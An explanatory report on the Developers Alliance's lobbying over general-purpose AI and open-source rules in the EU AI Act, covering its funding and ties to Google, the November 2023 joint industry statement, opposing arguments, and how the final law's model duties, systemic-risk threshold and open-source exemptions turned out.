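# Developers Alliance lobbying on general-purpose AI and open source in the EU AI Act

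## Who is the Developers Alliance, and how did it lobby on the AI Act?

The Developers Alliance, legally the Application Developers Alliance, is a US trade association that says it speaks for software developers. It lobbied on the AI Act, the artificial intelligence law that the European Union negotiated between April 2021 and December 2023. Negotiators argued over what the law should require of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. They also argued over how far to exempt open-source developers, who publish their software or models for anyone to use, change and share.

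There is little public record of the Alliance's lobbying on the AI Act. The only document on the Act known to carry its name is a joint statement of 27 November 2023, which it signed with five other associations. Somewhat more is known about its members and size, from registers, tax returns and research by campaign groups.

### Members and self-description

The association began in 2011. By May 2012, according to *Application Developers Alliance Adds New Members* (Taft, 2012), it had more than 6,000 individual developers and dozens of companies as members, including Google, the hosting company Rackspace and the media company CBS Interactive.

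The Developers Alliance described itself to the EU in the Transparency Register, a public list where organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their aims, staff and spending. An archived copy of its entry, LobbyFacts' *Application Developers Alliance (Developers Alliance)*, lists its members as developers, designers, publishers, platforms, device manufacturers, carriers and other service providers. The entry also lists the EU policies that the Alliance follows, starting with artificial intelligence.

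That broad membership matters because the AI Act gives different members different roles. A company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is a provider. A small studio that builds its own AI system on somebody else's model is a downstream provider, and an organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a deployer. All of them might want less paperwork, but if the law requires little of the model's maker, the studio may have to meet its own duties without knowing much about the model. An association that represents both model makers and such studios has to decide whose needs to put first, and nothing public shows how the Alliance decides.

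The Alliance emphasises small companies when it describes its work. In a response to a US government consultation, the Developers Alliance (2025) called itself the leading advocacy organisation for application developers, the companies they lead and the industries that depend on them, and warned against "regulatory burdens that only the largest companies can comply with". In April 2025 three independent app developers joined its advisory board to advise on subjects including AI regulation (Hainzinger, 2025, *Developers Alliance announces new advisory board*). They joined well after the EU had settled the AI Act, so their appointment is weak evidence of who shaped the Alliance's views in 2023.

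Several groups have similar names. ACT | The App Association and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, are separate organizations. Lucido's *Developers Alliance* lists a second US nonprofit, called simply Developers Alliance, with revenue of $361,000 and no expenses in 2024. No document establishes how it relates to the older association. The older association's income collapsed in the same year, so its work may have been moving to the second nonprofit, but this is only a guess.

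### Who pays for it

No public document shows who pays the Alliance how much. Tax-exempt organisations in the United States file a yearly return called Form 990, and ProPublica's *Application Developers Alliance* collects the association's returns for 2012 to 2024. The returns list income by type but don't name the payers. In 2012 nearly all the income was contributions. In every later year practically all of it was listed as "program services", a heading that a trade association can use for members' dues.

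| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1,326,188 | $1,140,422 | $424,668 |
| 2021 | $2,825,749 | $1,203,557 | $2,046,860 |
| 2022 | $1,650,014 | $3,034,223 | $662,651 |
| 2023 | $1,155,000 | $1,322,556 | $495,095 |
| 2024 | $250,454 | $688,427 | $57,122 |

The Alliance's revenue peaked at $5.6 million in 2014, long before the AI Act negotiations. During the negotiations it had one good year, 2021, and then shrank. In 2022 it spent $3.0 million, almost twice its income. Salaries and executive pay account for roughly $780,000 of that. It is unclear how the Alliance spent the rest, and nothing connects that money with Brussels.

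Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the only large technology company that recent evidence ties to the Alliance. *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, by Silva, Vranken and Bank, lists the Alliance among the associations Alphabet belongs to, but gives no amount for any payment. The three wrote for SOMO, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which all campaign against corporate power over politics. They studied the people who registered for European Commission workshops in March 2024 on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. They traced trade associations' ties using lobbying data, the associations' own websites and declarations, and the companies' disclosures to US investors.

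Their article also listed the Alliance among associations that had not disclosed such ties when they registered. That claim is now doubtful, because a correction at the top of the article says that the Commission had given the researchers incomplete documents and that many registrants had declared their affiliations. The correction does not affect the finding that Alphabet is a member.

The Alliance has a second link to Google through its board. Its returns list a Kareem Ghanem as an unpaid director from 2022 onwards. The Org's career profile, *Kareem Ghanem*, describes Ghanem as a senior director of government affairs and public policy at Google and a board member of the Developers Alliance. The profile gives 2025 as the year Ghanem joined Google but also lists what look like earlier jobs there, so it is unclear what post Ghanem held while the EU was negotiating. One seat would not give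 Google control of the board, which had nine voting members in 2024.

LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20* lists associations in the lobbying networks of 20 leading companies. One entry begins "Application Developers" and is probably the Alliance. The list gives no amounts.

This evidence supports saying that Google belongs to the Alliance and very likely pays dues. It does not support saying that the Alliance is "funded by Big Tech", if that means several large companies provide most of its money. The 2012 member list is too old to support that claim for the 2020s. By comparison, Silva and colleagues report that ACT | The App Association confirmed in 2023 that half of its $13.5 million budget came from Apple. The Developers Alliance is not known to have made a similar admission or replied to the article.

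Positions that the Alliance shares with Google are even weaker evidence of a tie between them. In April 2025 the Alliance's chair, Jake Ward, attacked the Commission for its findings of non-compliance under the Digital Markets Act, a law that binds Google. He said developers would face higher prices and more red tape (Harris, 2025, *Developers Alliance reacts to european DMA investigation*), but a developer with no tie to Google could hold the same view.

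### Its presence in Brussels

The Alliance first joined the Transparency Register on 26 September 2014. Its archived entry lists two lobbyists, who together filled the equivalent of 1.25 full-time posts. One of them had a pass to the European Parliament. The entry also lists nine meetings with the Commission but gives no figure for lobbying costs. It places the head office in Houston, while the 2024 tax return places it in Washington, and both addresses are private mailboxes.

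These register figures are old. LobbyFacts warns that it could not keep its data up to date after the register changed format on 20 September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Most of the nine meetings probably took place before the proposal, but the card gives no dates, officials or subjects for them. No current register entry for the Alliance was found, nor any record of a meeting on AI with a Commission official or a member of the European Parliament. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because in those years the Commission published only the meetings of its commissioners, their close advisers and its directors-general. The Alliance could have met the officials who drafted the text without any published record.

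In 2015 the Alliance spent $818,247 in Europe and had two offices and five employees there, according to its tax return on Siviq, a site that extracts data from such filings. Siviq's *Application Developers Alliance* shows that by 2024 this had fallen to $93,310, one office and one employee. The figures for 2021 to 2023, the most relevant years, are missing. If the decline was fairly steady, the Alliance worked on the AI Act with a European staff of one or two.

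Other lobbyists had far more money. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports that digital companies and their associations spent €97 million on EU lobbying in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, based on Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's count of declarations in the Transparency Register. These totals cover every digital law, so they don't show how much was spent on the AI Act, and they depend on lobbyists declaring their spending honestly. The Alliance's entire European spending in 2024 would be less than 0.1% of the 2023 total.

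According to the workshop study, 48 Alphabet employees registered for the company's Digital Markets Act workshop, along with 24 people from law firms that worked for it, 28 from lobbying consultancies and 13 from associations to which it belonged. The Alliance was one of at least seven such associations. The workshop concerned a different law and took place in a later year, but this suggests that Google hardly depended on the Alliance to be heard in Brussels, though the Alliance could offer Google, or anyone else, the claim to speak for developers.

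### The drafts, and where the Alliance appears

The Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft took a risk-based approach, setting duties according to how dangerous a use of AI was. It banned a few uses and put heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most other systems faced few duties or none.

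General-purpose AI did not fit this scheme well, because its makers do not choose a single use for it. The Mozilla Foundation, which wanted stricter rules, pointed out that under the Commission's draft a system with no specific purpose would not automatically count as high-risk. This in effect exempted the developers of such systems from several requirements.

The Commission took comments on the proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. None is known to be from the Alliance, though it may have sent one that went unnoticed. No other consultation response on the AI Act from 2021 or later can be attributed to it. In October 2021, ten industry bodies wrote to the EU institutions in ZPP's *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (2021). They included two of the Alliance's later co-signatories, the Computer & Communications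 Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), but not the Alliance itself.

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and of the directly elected Parliament. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, as GitHub executive Shelley McKinley noted in Fortune (2023). Its text brought general-purpose AI into the law for the first time, but the Council was still thinking about eventual uses. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, the concern was that somebody might build a general-purpose system into another system that then became high-risk.

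*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity then took EU legislators by surprise. In June 2023 the Parliament went further than the Council and proposed duties for providers of "foundation models", its term for roughly what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. Providers would have to assess risks and document their models regardless of how the models were later used. The Parliament's text would also protect developers of open-source AI components by placing responsibility on whoever put a component into an AI application. McKinley, whose company hosts much of the world's open-source code, urged the EU to keep this arrangement.

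The main dispute was over whether to place duties on the model itself. Industry associations argued that this broke with the risk-based approach, since a model has no use until somebody gives it one. Supporters of the duties answered that some risks begin with the model and that only its developer can deal with them.

The Parliament, Council and Commission settle such differences in closed negotiations called trilogues. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated for the member states. It proposed modest duties for foundation models in general and stricter ones for the most capable. The final law kept a version of the stricter tier, under the label "systemic risk". In late September, 15 industry associations issued a joint statement on these negotiations. CCIA Europe's announcement, *AI Act* (2023), does not list them, so it is unclear whether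 the Alliance was one of them.

In November the talks stalled. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young company in the field, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Parliament would not accept a law that left out foundation models, and the negotiators had weeks before their planned final session in early December.

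DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), dated 27 November, criticises the proposed rules for general-purpose AI. The Developers Alliance signed it along with BSA | The Software Alliance, CCIA, DOT Europe, the German internet association eco, and ITI. Nothing indicates which of the six drafted it. By then, three of the EU's largest governments had already begun arguing against binding duties on models.

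## What did it ask for, and how did opponents answer?

### The November 2023 statement

The Alliance signed a joint statement on 27 November 2023. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), the copy on a co-signatory's website, is about 400 words long. The six associations wrote as representatives of "European and International companies" in information technology, a broader group than the app developers the Alliance usually speaks for.

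They mainly objected that the negotiators were regulating a kind of technology. They argued that the Act should instead regulate each use of an AI system according to its risk. On this view, if one model both drafts advertisements and screens job applicants, only the screening needs heavy rules. They also complained that the proposals' definitions of general-purpose AI and foundation models were unclear and differed from one another. This complaint was fair, since the Parliament and the Council had started from different terms.

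The signatories then criticised the plan to single out some models as "highly capable" or "high impact", saying that the criteria had no clear link to the risk of the systems built with those models. They wanted any technical measure of capability to rest on a thorough assessment of the scientific consensus and on consultation with industry, academics and civil society. They proposed no measure of their own. The planned final session was only days away, which left no time for such an assessment, so in practice they were asking to drop or postpone the measure.

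They did not reject all duties on foundation models, but they wrote that any such duties should take account of international talks already under way and allow for co-regulation, in which companies and outside experts help shape the rules. France, Germany and Italy took a harder line that month. According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the three governments also saw the risk as lying in applications of AI rather than in the technology, but they opposed any two-tier scheme for foundation models, whatever its criteria. Their proposed codes of conduct would require only that developers publish a "model card" describing each model.

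One request from the six associations would have added an obligation. They wanted the Act to set up a formal mechanism for foundation model providers and deployers to share "relevant and necessary information", including what a model can and cannot do. This is the most useful line in the statement for small businesses that build on other companies' models and have to meet duties of their own. The signatories did not say who would decide what was necessary, or whether a provider could withhold trade secrets. They also mentioned deployers but not the downstream providers that build systems on a model, whom they probably meant to include.

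Finally, the signatories opposed new requirements on the use of copyrighted works to train AI. EU copyright law already allowed text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, unless the rightsholder opted out. The signatories argued that these rules could deal with AI, and that copyright did not belong in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights. They also objected that the requirements had been added late, without an impact assessment or consultation. They did not discuss how rightsholders could find out whether a developer had respected their opt-outs, although the need to check this is the main practical reason to want more disclosure.

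### What the Alliance signed and what its allies signed

The Alliance has no known position paper on the AI Act, although there may be one on its website or the Commission's feedback portal. The best evidence of what it wanted is therefore the November statement, a joint text that shows only what six associations could all accept. The signatories mentioned neither open source nor small firms, so the statement is not evidence of the Alliance's view on open source.

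Other trade associations did raise open source, mostly in statements the Alliance did not sign. The joint letter of October 2021, in ZPP's copy, concerned companies that offer general-purpose tools or open-source models which others then put to high-risk uses. Its example was a police force adopting an open tool for detecting deepfakes. The signatories said the original provider in such cases often has neither the knowledge nor the means to meet the Act's duties.

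On 27 September 2022, ten associations urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act altogether. The press release from BSA (2022), which led the effort, does not name the other nine. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, identifies one as Allied for Startups, a network of startup associations. It is unclear whether the Developers Alliance also signed.

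The statement of 29 September 2023, which CCIA Europe led, is better documented. BVDW's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) lists all 15 signatories. The Alliance is not among them, but the other five signatories of the November statement are. In September those five asked the EU to "support and preserve" open-source AI in Europe, but the November text they signed with the Alliance left this request out. Nobody has explained the omission, which may simply reflect the November text's narrower subject.

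The Alliance is also not among the 14 signatories of the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, an undated text written while the Parliament was still drafting its position. These absences may mean only that nobody asked the Alliance to sign.

| Date | Signatories | Did the Alliance sign? | Main point on general-purpose AI | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
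| 4 October 2021 | 10 | No | Clarify roles, since providers often cannot comply | Providers of open-source models face the same problem |
| 27 September 2022 | 10, led by BSA | Unknown | Leave it out of the Act | Including it would badly harm open-source development |
| 29 September 2023 | 15, led by CCIA Europe | No | Cover it only in high-risk uses | Support and preserve it |
| 27 November 2023 | 6 | Yes | Link duties to risk and share information | Not mentioned |

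### Can anyone judge a model before it has a use?

The Alliance's objection to regulating types of technology depends on an argument that its ally Allied for Startups (2023) made more fully: a general-purpose model by definition has no specific purpose, so rules for such models contradict a law that sorts AI by purpose.

Tech Monitor describes an example that the ten associations gave in 2022. A developer makes a tool that extracts information from documents such as university transcripts and government forms, and expects customers to adapt it. Under the proposal then before the Council, the developer would have to assess the risks in every sector where a customer might use the tool. It would also have to keep monitoring the tool in operation, which could conflict with data protection law if customers used it on personal data.

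France had made that proposal in May 2022, while it chaired the Council. The proposal would have applied rules on risk management, data governance, transparency and security to general-purpose AI. Several powerful opponents made the same case against it. According to Schyns, Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems are not in themselves high-risk, and that some of the duties would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote in an open letter that nobody could comply with the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. The US government sent the Council's presidency a paper with a similar warning.

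Critics replied that some risks exist before anyone chooses a use. The AI Now Institute, a research group, published a brief with academics and other researchers arguing that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. More than 50 organisations and individuals endorsed the brief. According to the Mozilla Foundation, one of whose staff co-wrote it, the brief called for regulation across a model's whole life cycle. One reason to start early, according to Schyns, is that a model may absorb bias from its training data, and every product that a company builds on the model may then inherit that bias.

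Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* agrees with the industry that some risks depend on the context of use, and that the company that builds the application should deal with them. But it says other risks "can best — or only — be addressed upstream" by the model's original developers. Adam Leon Smith, a UK representative to the EU's AI standards group, went further in Tech Monitor. He argued that a component's unknown uses were a reason to regulate it, because the risk may be greater when people use it in a way that its developers did not foresee.

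The two sides were partly arguing about different duties. A developer cannot assess how a document-reading model will affect loan applicants if no bank has yet thought of using it for loans. But the developer can check what data went into the model, how often it misreads a document and whether it does worse in some languages. These facts matter in every later use. The November signatories seem to have accepted this when they asked for information about models' capabilities and limitations, since providers can share only what they can find out.

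Some members of the European Parliament accepted much of the industry's argument but thought certain duties could apply in advance. Schyns reports that Renew, the liberal group, proposed requiring the original providers to comply only with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party would have added risk management, data governance and transparency. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk.

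The industry's argument is strong against the Greens' and the Left's amendments, which would have imposed all the high-risk duties on tools that might never do anything dangerous. It is much weaker against a duty to test and document a model, which is closer to what the Parliament adopted in June 2023.

The complaint about "highly capable" models is harder to settle. A very capable model may pose little risk if it only summarises meeting notes. But a regulator can estimate a model's capability before release, and if it waits to see how people use the model, it can act only afterwards. The signatories were right to ask for evidence that the chosen measure tracks risk, but an imperfect measure may still be better than none.

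### Small developers on both sides

Allied for Startups argued that duties on general-purpose AI would create barriers to entry and discourage companies from making systems that startups could use. It cited a December 2022 survey in which 45% of startups considered their AI system general-purpose, which would bring them under the rules.

That survey figure is based on how companies described their own products, months before the Parliament adopted its duties for foundation models. A company that adds features to someone else's model might well call its product general-purpose without being the provider of any model. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many startups would have had to meet those duties.

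The most direct reply came from another association of small businesses, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the alliance put its network at 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms and said that many AI developers depend on services from a handful of companies. It asked for duties to be balanced along the whole chain from model maker to user, and accused large technology companies of trying to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act.

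A small firm that builds a hiring tool on a large company's model illustrates the concern. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the firm has to show that its tool meets the Act's standards, including those for data, but it has never seen the data used to train the model. If the law exempts the model's maker, the firm is solely responsible for complying, and the maker has no duty to help even though it could answer questions about the data.

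In response, the undated statement and DigitalEurope, another trade association, both asked that companies be free to divide the responsibilities by contract. The 15 associations of September 2023 also wanted developers to be able to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what others do. These options suit a buyer who can bargain, but a small firm that depends on one of a few suppliers may have to accept the supplier's terms. If the supplier forbids high-risk uses, the firm cannot lawfully sell its hiring tool without finding another model.

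Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign the 2022 statement. The association advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms. Schyns does not name the companies, so the claim relies on Toffaletti's account. Schyns also notes that Allied for Startups, which did sign, is sponsored by Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Allied for Startups replied that it forms its positions with its member associations and that many European startups would fall under the rules too. Both groups may have represented their members honestly, since startups that train models want different things from the law than startups that rent them.

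Lawmakers can ease this conflict by asking less of small model developers than of large ones. Mozilla suggested such a compromise during the deadlock of November 2023, with binding rules for developers of foundation models that would not unnecessarily constrain smaller challengers. Another way to ask less of small developers is to set a stricter tier for the most capable models. The signatories of the November statement attacked the criteria for such a tier without suggesting better ones. This was an odd choice for an association that speaks for small developers, because most of them would probably have stayed below any threshold. The signatories' request for information sharing, however, was close to what the DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted.

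### Would the duties have chilled open source?

The ten associations made the industry's fullest argument about open source in their 2022 statement, in a passage quoted in Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). They said that the French proposal would make open-source developers comply at every stage of development, whatever the risk and even if they never put a product on the market. They said it would also extend responsibility to everyone who had worked on code that might one day become part of a general-purpose tool. Brookings (2022), a US think tank, similarly warned that the Council's proposal would create legal liability for open-source models and so undermine their development.

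Leon Smith thought this was exaggerated. The draft let developers avoid the duties by stating a limit on use in their instructions, and open-source software usually comes with legal documents anyway, so he expected "an extra line or two". This answers the complaint about paperwork well, but it answers the objection on principle less well, because many people understand open source to mean software that anyone may use for any purpose, and a developer who rules out some uses gives up part of that.

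By 2023, organisations that publish and host open-source AI were making their own case. Akin Gump's *Technology Organizations Address Open-Source Development in EU AI Act* (2023) dates their joint paper to 26 July. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* lists the signatories as Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. They made five requests, including a clearer definition of AI components and proportionate requirements for foundation models.

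They shared the trade associations' fear of a chilling effect. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat open-source projects like commercial products or finished AI systems, which would not fit how individual developers and non-profit researchers work. But they did not argue against regulating models. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* called rules for foundation models "very welcome", but warned that the rules as drafted would put open-source developers at a disadvantage against large technology companies, whose models are mostly closed.

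In 2022, the ten associations cited harm to open-source developers as a reason to exempt all general-purpose AI, including the largest companies' closed models. The July coalition weakened that argument by asking for rules that distinguished open-source development from closed models. If the aim is to protect volunteers and researchers, it is enough to exempt them or give them lighter duties, without exempting Google's or Microsoft's commercial models.

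Lighter duties for open source can make compliance harder for businesses that build on open models. Under the Parliament's text, which Shelley McKinley defended in Fortune, a small firm that puts an open-source component into its application is responsible for compliance. The firm can inspect and change the component, which it could not do with a closed one. But it may have no provider to ask about the training data, and so could face the problem that the DIGITAL SME Alliance described.

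The Alliance is not known to have taken a side in these debates. It may well have agreed with its allies, since many app developers use open-source software, but no document shows that it asked the EU for an open-source exemption.

### What the Alliance told the US government in 2025

The Developers Alliance's fullest known statement on AI regulation under its own name is its 14 March 2025 response to the White House, which was preparing a national AI plan. The Alliance called for "a unified federal approach to managing the risks of the most powerful models" and wanted individual states to deal with specific risks from consumer apps. It opposed new laws that duplicate existing ones. The response does not mention the AI Act or open source.

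Parts of this match the statement the Alliance had signed in Brussels sixteen months earlier. In 2023 it said existing copyright law could handle AI training, and in 2025 it said discrimination was already illegal and needed no separate AI law. Its positions on models differed. In the November 2023 statement, it objected to regulating types of technology and to singling out models for their capability. In 2025 it singled out the "most powerful" models itself and asked for rules that fit the risks of each industry "or AI type".

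The Alliance may not have changed its position as much as it seems. In 2023 the signatories criticised particular criteria but did not reject the idea of special rules for some models. In 2025 the Alliance did not say how to identify the most powerful models or what their makers should have to do, so its "approach" could mean anything from binding tests to voluntary guidance. Its immediate worry was the number of state laws. It counted more than 700 AI bills in the states in 2024, and it could want a single federal policy to spare developers from following dozens of different state laws without thinking that powerful models need much regulation.

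The Alliance's criticism of Colorado is harder to reconcile with the 2023 text. In Brussels, it had argued for regulating uses of AI instead of models. Colorado's law targeted discrimination by AI, a harm that arises when somebody uses a system to make decisions about people. The Alliance objected that the law required annual impact assessments from anyone who develops or uses AI, even without a complaint, and called this prohibitively costly for startups. But rules on uses fall most directly on companies that build and run applications, which the Alliance says it represents.

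## What did the final law say on each point?

The final law regulates both uses and models. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 8 December 2023, eleven days after the Alliance signed the joint statement, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It kept the Commission's basic scheme of heavy duties for high-risk uses and added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which places duties on a model's provider regardless of how anyone later uses the model.

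The six associations got some of what they had asked for in November 2023:

| Request | Final law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses of AI, not types of technology | Duties on all general-purpose AI models | Refused |
| Clear and consistent definitions | One term in the law, with a numerical test only in later guidelines | Partly met |
| Link any stricter tier to risk | A tier based on capability, but a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Partly met |
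| Assess the science and consult before choosing a measure | A fixed threshold, which the Commission can revise | Refused |
| Co-regulation that takes account of international talks | Codes of practice that take account of international approaches, backed by binding duties | Met |
| Information sharing between model providers and the businesses that use their models | Providers must inform businesses that build on their models | Met, except for most open-source models |
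| No new copyright requirements | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Refused |

### Duties on every model

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists four main duties. A provider must document how it trained and tested its model, and show the documentation to regulators on request. It must give businesses that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

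None of this requires a provider to guess what its customers will do, a requirement that had been the industry's best objection to France's 2022 proposal. The associations lost on the principle, but the duties on ordinary models are much lighter than those they opposed in 2022.

The information duty is close to what the November signatories wanted. They had left open whether providers could withhold trade secrets. The final text lets providers protect trade secrets, but an annex sets the minimum information they must supply. The information goes to companies that build the model into a system. Deployers, whom the signatories had named, have no direct right to it.

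The signatories lost on copyright, though the duty to have a copyright policy is milder than it looks. The policy must respect the opt-outs that rightsholders declare under the existing rules on text and data mining, so it helps enforce the law that the signatories had called sufficient. The public summary is a new duty, and it gives rightsholders some idea of what a developer used, but it won't necessarily show whether a particular book or photograph was in the training data.

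### The stricter tier

A model falls into the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate with technical tools such as benchmarks. *Article 51* presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also decide to place a model in the tier, including after an alert from a panel of scientists, based on other criteria such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the training data and the number of business users.

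Providers in this tier must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, according to RGPD's *Article 55*. A chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), also lists duties to report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The November signatories had complained that the criteria were not clearly linked to the risk of the systems built with a model. Lawmakers avoided this objection by defining a different risk. In the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread at scale to the products built on them. The provider must address these risks even if a particular customer's use is harmless.

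Providers can contest the systemic-risk label. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that, exceptionally, its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. Unless the provider proves this to the Commission, the model stays in the tier. If the Commission designated the model using the other criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

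The signatories had a point about the threshold, because the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to capability. A developer with better methods can get the same performance with less computing. The law requires the Commission to update the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, and by May 2026 the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". However, a developer can estimate its computing before training begins, while benchmarks require a model to test. The signatories wanted the scientific work done before lawmakers chose a measure, but lawmakers chose one and left the Commission to correct it.

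### Codes of practice

The signatories did best on co-regulation. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, providers may follow a code of practice to show that they comply with their duties. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

France, Germany and Italy had also wanted codes, but with no sanctions at first, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*. The EU would have introduced sanctions only after systematic breaches and an analysis of what had gone wrong. In the final law, the code is voluntary but the duties are binding, and the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

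The Commission published three documents in July 2025, shortly before the duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* dates the code of practice to 10 July, the guidelines to 18 July and the template for the training summary to 24 July. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers in the stricter tier. According to the headline of PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, Meta refused to sign the code, but the duties still applied to Meta.

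The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also filled a gap that the signatories had complained about. The Act uses a single term, "general-purpose AI model", but sets no numerical threshold for it. According to PPC Land, the Commission's rule of thumb covers models trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, so this is the Commission's reading of the law.

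The Commission could not fine model providers for the first year. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What open-source developers escape

The final law has several exemptions for open source. They depend on whether a developer releases a finished system (such as a chatbot), the trained model inside it, or another component.

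| Provision | Who benefits | What they escape | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | Those who release open-source AI systems | The whole Act | No exemption for high-risk systems, banned practices or systems with transparency duties |
| Article 53(2) | Providers of open-source general-purpose AI models | Technical documentation and information for businesses that build on the model | Copyright policy, training summary and cooperation with regulators remain; no exemption for models with systemic risk |
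| Article 54(6) | Providers of such models based outside the EU | Appointing a representative in the EU | No exemption for models with systemic risk |
| Article 25(4) | Suppliers of open-source tools, services, processes and components | A written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system | No exemption for general-purpose AI models |

The exemption for open-source systems is the broadest, but it has major exceptions. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, it doesn't apply if someone markets the system as high-risk, or if the system falls under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which sets transparency duties such as marking AI-generated images. An open-source image generator can therefore have duties even if nobody earns money from it. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns developers that the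 exemptions are limited.

To count as open source, a model needs a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the model's weights (the learned values of its parameters) and information on its architecture and use. Under Recital 102 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, the licence may require users to credit the original developer and distribute the model under similar terms.

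Recital 103 also denies the exemption to components that a developer sells or otherwise earns money from, for example through paid technical support, a related software platform or the use of personal data. It makes exceptions for transactions between very small firms and for personal data used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Posting a component in an open repository does not count as earning money from it. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding on their own. If regulators follow this one, a startup that gives its model away and makes its money by selling support would lose the exemption. For an ordinary model, losing it mainly means having to write the same documentation as a closed competitor.

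The July 2023 coalition of open-source organisations had asked for rules that treat open development differently from closed models, and it got them on documentation. But the final law kept a drawback for small businesses that was also in the Parliament's text. A firm that builds on an exempt open model has no right to information under Article 53 and must rely on what the developer publishes.

Article 25(4) might help that firm. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of open-source components does not cover general-purpose AI models, even open ones. This requirement seems hard to apply to a developer who posts a model online and never learns who downloaded it.

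### A worked example

Suppose that a company releases an open model with 70 billion parameters, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. A common estimate of training computing is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is well above the 10^23 threshold in the guidelines, so the company provides a general-purpose AI model. It is below 10^25, so the law does not presume systemic risk. If the licence is open and the company earns nothing from the model, it needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but no technical documentation.

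A small firm then downloads the model and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further for a particular job. It uses 1 billion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

Fine-tuning could make the firm a model provider too, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification creates a new model. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that the indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used for the original. For this model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, 5,000 times what the firm used.

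The company may not know how much computing went into the original model, since an exempt developer has no duty to document it. If so, according to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines use a third of 10^23 instead, or a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk. The company's computing is still about an eightieth of the lower figure.

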